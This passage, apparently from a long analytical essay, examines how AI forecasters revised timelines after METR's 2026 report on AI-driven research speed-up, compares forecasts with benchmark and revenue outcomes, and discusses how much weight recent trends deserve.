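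Tadepalli calculates that even if AI made researchers only seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. He doubts its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

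The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose. The researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the figure omits whatever they had gained from earlier AI. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. If the contributions of AI and experimental compute multiply, 1.12 and 1.24 give about 1.4, which is far below METR's main estimate of 1.9 but matches the estimate that includes all developers. The dispute therefore depends partly on which measure of progress is right.

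Google DeepMind's recovery also supports his view. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with their rivals on public benchmarks, although many people, including Tadepalli, had believed its internal models were weaker. If better internal AI were already decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that it may still trail on unreleased models.

Finally, Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that METR's report had made them feel physically ill. It would be a mistake to shorten a timeline sharply after evidence of acceleration but barely lengthen it after evidence against it. Over the two years, though, forecasters moved in both directions, and they lengthened their timelines substantially in 2025.

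### Was the November revision too large?

The AI Futures Project can reply that METR's finding was one of Alexander's exceptions. Its members estimate from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model. When something that improbable happens, the model is probably flawed and needs more than a small adjustment.

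But Alexander also notes that it takes strong evidence to show that something very unlikely has happened. People believe a single witness who reports a yellow car, but not one who reports a flying saucer. To raise the probability from 4% to 50%, a report like METR's would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it weren't. METR's access to internal data might make the report that informative. Still, the 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and METR considers that guess very uncertain.

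One of the group's methods does not account for this uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues keep only the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7, and the median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Several methods therefore give roughly the same period, but they are not separate pieces of evidence, because some rely on the disputed self-reports and none is independent of the recent acceleration.

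Mowshowitz thinks many people were right to revise their forecasts but should have done so earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasters who had followed the companies' own statements would have learned less from METR's report, and Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes to his forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) similarly found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

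Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

Forecasters also disagree widely after reading the same news. In late November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%. People who disagree this much about what limits AI progress will also disagree about how far METR's report should move a forecast.

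### Waiting before reassessing

Greenblatt has suggested waiting before reacting to a new model. Before GPT-5 came out, he planned to reassess his timelines two to six weeks after its release, when people would better understand what it could do. Early impressions depend heavily on demonstrations, the quality of the launch and what people had hoped for, all of which distorted the reception of GPT-5. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report, while Tadepalli published his second thoughts seventeen days after it.

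Greenblatt published his reassessment later in August 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than he had thought. He explained that if progress had been very fast, models might already have been able to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but with no very large jumps.

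A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Greenblatt answered that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The release had prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year, and he agreed that a different title might have been more accurate. This is a good answer to the claim that he overreacted to one release, because he had most of his evidence before GPT-5 appeared. It doesn't show that he weighed the 2025 evidence correctly, and he later said that the acceleration at Anthropic exceeded what he had expected for 2026.

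## The case that recent AI results deserve more weight

Waiting a few weeks after a release guards against mistaken first impressions, but it doesn't help forecasters if every release surprises them in the same direction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who dismiss the dangers of AI, try a new model, and then become much more worried. That is reasonable if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly. But people who already expect much better models, and expect to find them alarming, have reason to be alarmed now. Similarly, someone who is fairly sure that next year's models will shorten their timeline should shorten it today.

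The argument rests on the rule behind the excess-movement test, that today's probability should equal the average of later ones. This limits the chance of a large rise. If someone puts a danger at 1%, the chance that they will ever put it at 10% should be at most one in ten, because that chance alone accounts for the whole 1%.

A forecaster can still predict the direction in which a forecast will change. Someone who is 90% sure that a model will pass a test will probably end up at 100%, and the small chance of falling to zero balances the likely small rise. Carlsmith also allows that some people should expect to become more worried about AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance of AGI by some date, and a 5% chance of disaster if it arrives. The risk today is 4%, and it will probably rise to 5% when AGI appears, before anyone knows whether disaster will follow. A predictable rise from 4% to 20%,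 however, would be a mistake.

Carlsmith blames much of the problem on gut feelings, including his own. In April 2023 he read a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a world like the video game The Sims. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, although a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he had not doubted it. His remedy is to react earlier, so that the next model makes little difference to his beliefs. His argument suggests that forecasters who are repeatedly surprised in one direction have been giving too little weight to the progress they have already seen, but it doesn't justify large revisions on release day.

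### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some he made for LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. On the two benchmarks below, his forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% (his own) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
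| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (his own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, by a wide margin in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

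The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later revised to about 75%. But revenue grew faster than even that scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

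AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress about halfway between the older trend and the faster one. He attributes most of his misses to this, because the faster trend continued.

A forecast halfway between the two trends is reasonable if both are equally likely. But it will be wrong whichever trend continues, and wrong in the same direction on every question that depends on the general pace of AI. Todd's misses on mathematics and programming are therefore closer to one miss than two. They show that the faster trend lasted, but they are weaker evidence that a careful forecaster should have been sure of it in early 2025.

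His second explanation is that he made a mistake others can avoid. He had not fully appreciated that doubling a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as doubling it from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time is in effect predicting a slowdown.

Epoch AI found more mixed results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, its review of a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

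| Measure | Best result when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

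These forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were also unusual, in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too broad, but the two reviews are consistent, because people who already expected rapid progress predicted benchmarks fairly well while others underestimated it. Within the survey, though, those with shorter timelines forecast no better than the rest.

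The survey's FrontierMath forecast is good evidence for taking surprising new results seriously. The model o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the forecasters correctly expected 40% a year later. In August 2025, with more data, Todd expected only 32% at the end of 2026. But o3 had also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified by about 17 points, and the forecasters' prediction for that benchmark was too high.

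The forecasters' worst miss was on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. They did not underestimate everything about AI, though. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

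### How far back to look

Anyone who extends a trend into the future faces Todd's choice between two trends. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2024, it has doubled about every four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts the doubling time at 3.6 months.

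These differences compound. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and a forecaster could have extended it by the formula

horizon = 1 hour × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. They used new, harder tasks, so the figure doesn't continue the old series exactly, but it is much closer to 32 hours than to 7. Nobody had the 3.6-month figure in March 2025, because METR estimated it later. METR used a changed set of tasks for that estimate, so a line with that slope need not start at one hour.

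A forecaster could have come close by August 2025. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research that month gave doubling times of about 210 days for the whole record, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Extrapolating from March 2025 at those rates gives about 7, 10 and 23 hours. The 23-hour forecast was the most accurate, even though it used the shortest window and the least data.

Measurement problems don't explain the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

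Multiplying an AI time horizon by the same factor does not always require the same amount of progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the earlier growth easier to achieve, but the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

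Forecasters also had a reason to prefer the shorter record. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links the acceleration of 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models. When developers change how they train models, data from before the change become a poorer guide, and the experiments on system neglect suggest that people are slow to adjust to such changes. In the earlier formula, q is higher when the growth rate can shift, so new data should get more weight.

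But a window of recent data can be too short to give a reliable trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Those two models alone imply a doubling every two months, which would have brought the horizon to more than 300 hours by November. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

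Extrapolating from a short window can fail even when the data are accurate. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $30 billion in early April 2026, doubling about every 1.8 months. Twelve more doublings at that rate would take it past today's world GDP, roughly $120 trillion, in early 2028. The extrapolation had already failed by September 2026, for which it gives about $200 billion, three times the $65 billion that Todd reports.

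A longer window gave a better forecast. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold during 2025, from $0.9 billion, and the same pace gives about $46 billion for September 2026. That is too low, but it misses by much less than the other forecast, which is too high. Still, revenue growing tenfold every year would also pass world GDP, in about 2030. A forecaster can't tell from a fitted curve when the growth will end, whatever the window.

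### Test tasks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI has improved quickly but thinks forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high by this standard.

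The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch's capabilities index into time horizons. METR's measured horizon at 80% success passed 3 hours in April, and in October Todd thought it was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year. If 6 hours is about right, the conversion gave a horizon more than four times as long as METR's own measure. The remaining gap, between 12 minutes and 6 hours, is still a factor of 30.

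AI can have a much shorter time horizon on office work than on METR's tasks, even while its horizon on METR's tasks grows rapidly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most real work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. METR compares AI with a new hire who lacks that knowledge, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work.

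The 80% standard also makes Naam's internal figures sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible as stated, because a file was missing or the idea didn't work, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Critics have raised this problem with Naam, and have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied.

His more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October. If that continued, the test results would be a poor guide even to the pace of change in real work. But a forecaster who abandoned the longer trend because of this finding would be relying on only four months of data from one company.

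Other evidence supports Naam's view of how capable the models are. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check.

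Naam's objection is therefore strong against anyone who takes a horizon of 27 hours to mean that AI can be left alone with three days of ordinary work. It is weaker against Todd, because the forecasters he scored were predicting test results and their forecasts were still too low. Revenue is also some evidence against Naam's objection, because companies pay to use AI on their own messy problems and they paid much more than almost anyone forecast, though some of that spending may be experimental.

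### Wrong levels and wrong revisions

A forecaster can be too slow on average and still react too strongly to each release. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show why the two faults need separate tests. In January she predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. In March, after Opus 4.6, she called that much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She based the change on both the model's headline estimate of 12 hours and the fact that it had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

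Then in November METR reported 27 hours. At face value, that result means the January forecast was nearly right and the revision was a large overreaction. That conclusion may be unfair to Cotra, because METR's new tasks are harder, and the same models might have scored well above 27 hours on the kind of task she had in mind. The old tasks can't show whether they would have, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

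With many forecasts, the revision test can separate the two faults. As before, the error is the outcome minus the forecast:

error = a + b × revision + chance

Here *a* measures whether forecasts are too low or too high in general, and *b* measures whether the revisions are the right size. Suppose four forecasters predict benchmark scores, and each raises or lowers a forecast by 30 points when a new model comes out.

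| Forecaster | Average error after raising a forecast | Average error after lowering it | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low, but revises by the right amount | +20 | +20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right on average, but revises too much | −10 | +10 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Right on average, but revises too little | +10 | −10 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Too low, and revises too much | +10 | +30 | 20 | −1/3 |

The last forecaster should start 20 points higher and revise by 20 points instead of 30. The revision can look too small because the forecast is still too low afterward.

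The two faults also produce different patterns of revisions. When a forecaster starts too low and corrects slowly, most revisions are upward, whereas a forecaster who overreacts tends to undo earlier revisions. A forecaster with both faults raises the estimate, partly reverses the increase, then raises it again, ending higher than at the start.

Todd and Epoch AI mostly compare a single forecast per question with the outcome. These comparisons are evidence about *a*, and they suggest that many forecasters were too low. They provide almost no evidence about *b*, so the same forecasters may still have overreacted to individual models. The swings in AGI timelines during 2025 suggest that some revisions were too large, but a date that moves back two years and then forward again may have been too late the whole time.

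To estimate *b* properly, we would need forecasts that people update on a fixed schedule, on many questions that don't all depend on the same acceleration. AI forecasters more often publish a new number when a release has impressed or disappointed them, so the published forecasts leave out the times they saw a new model and didn't change their estimate.
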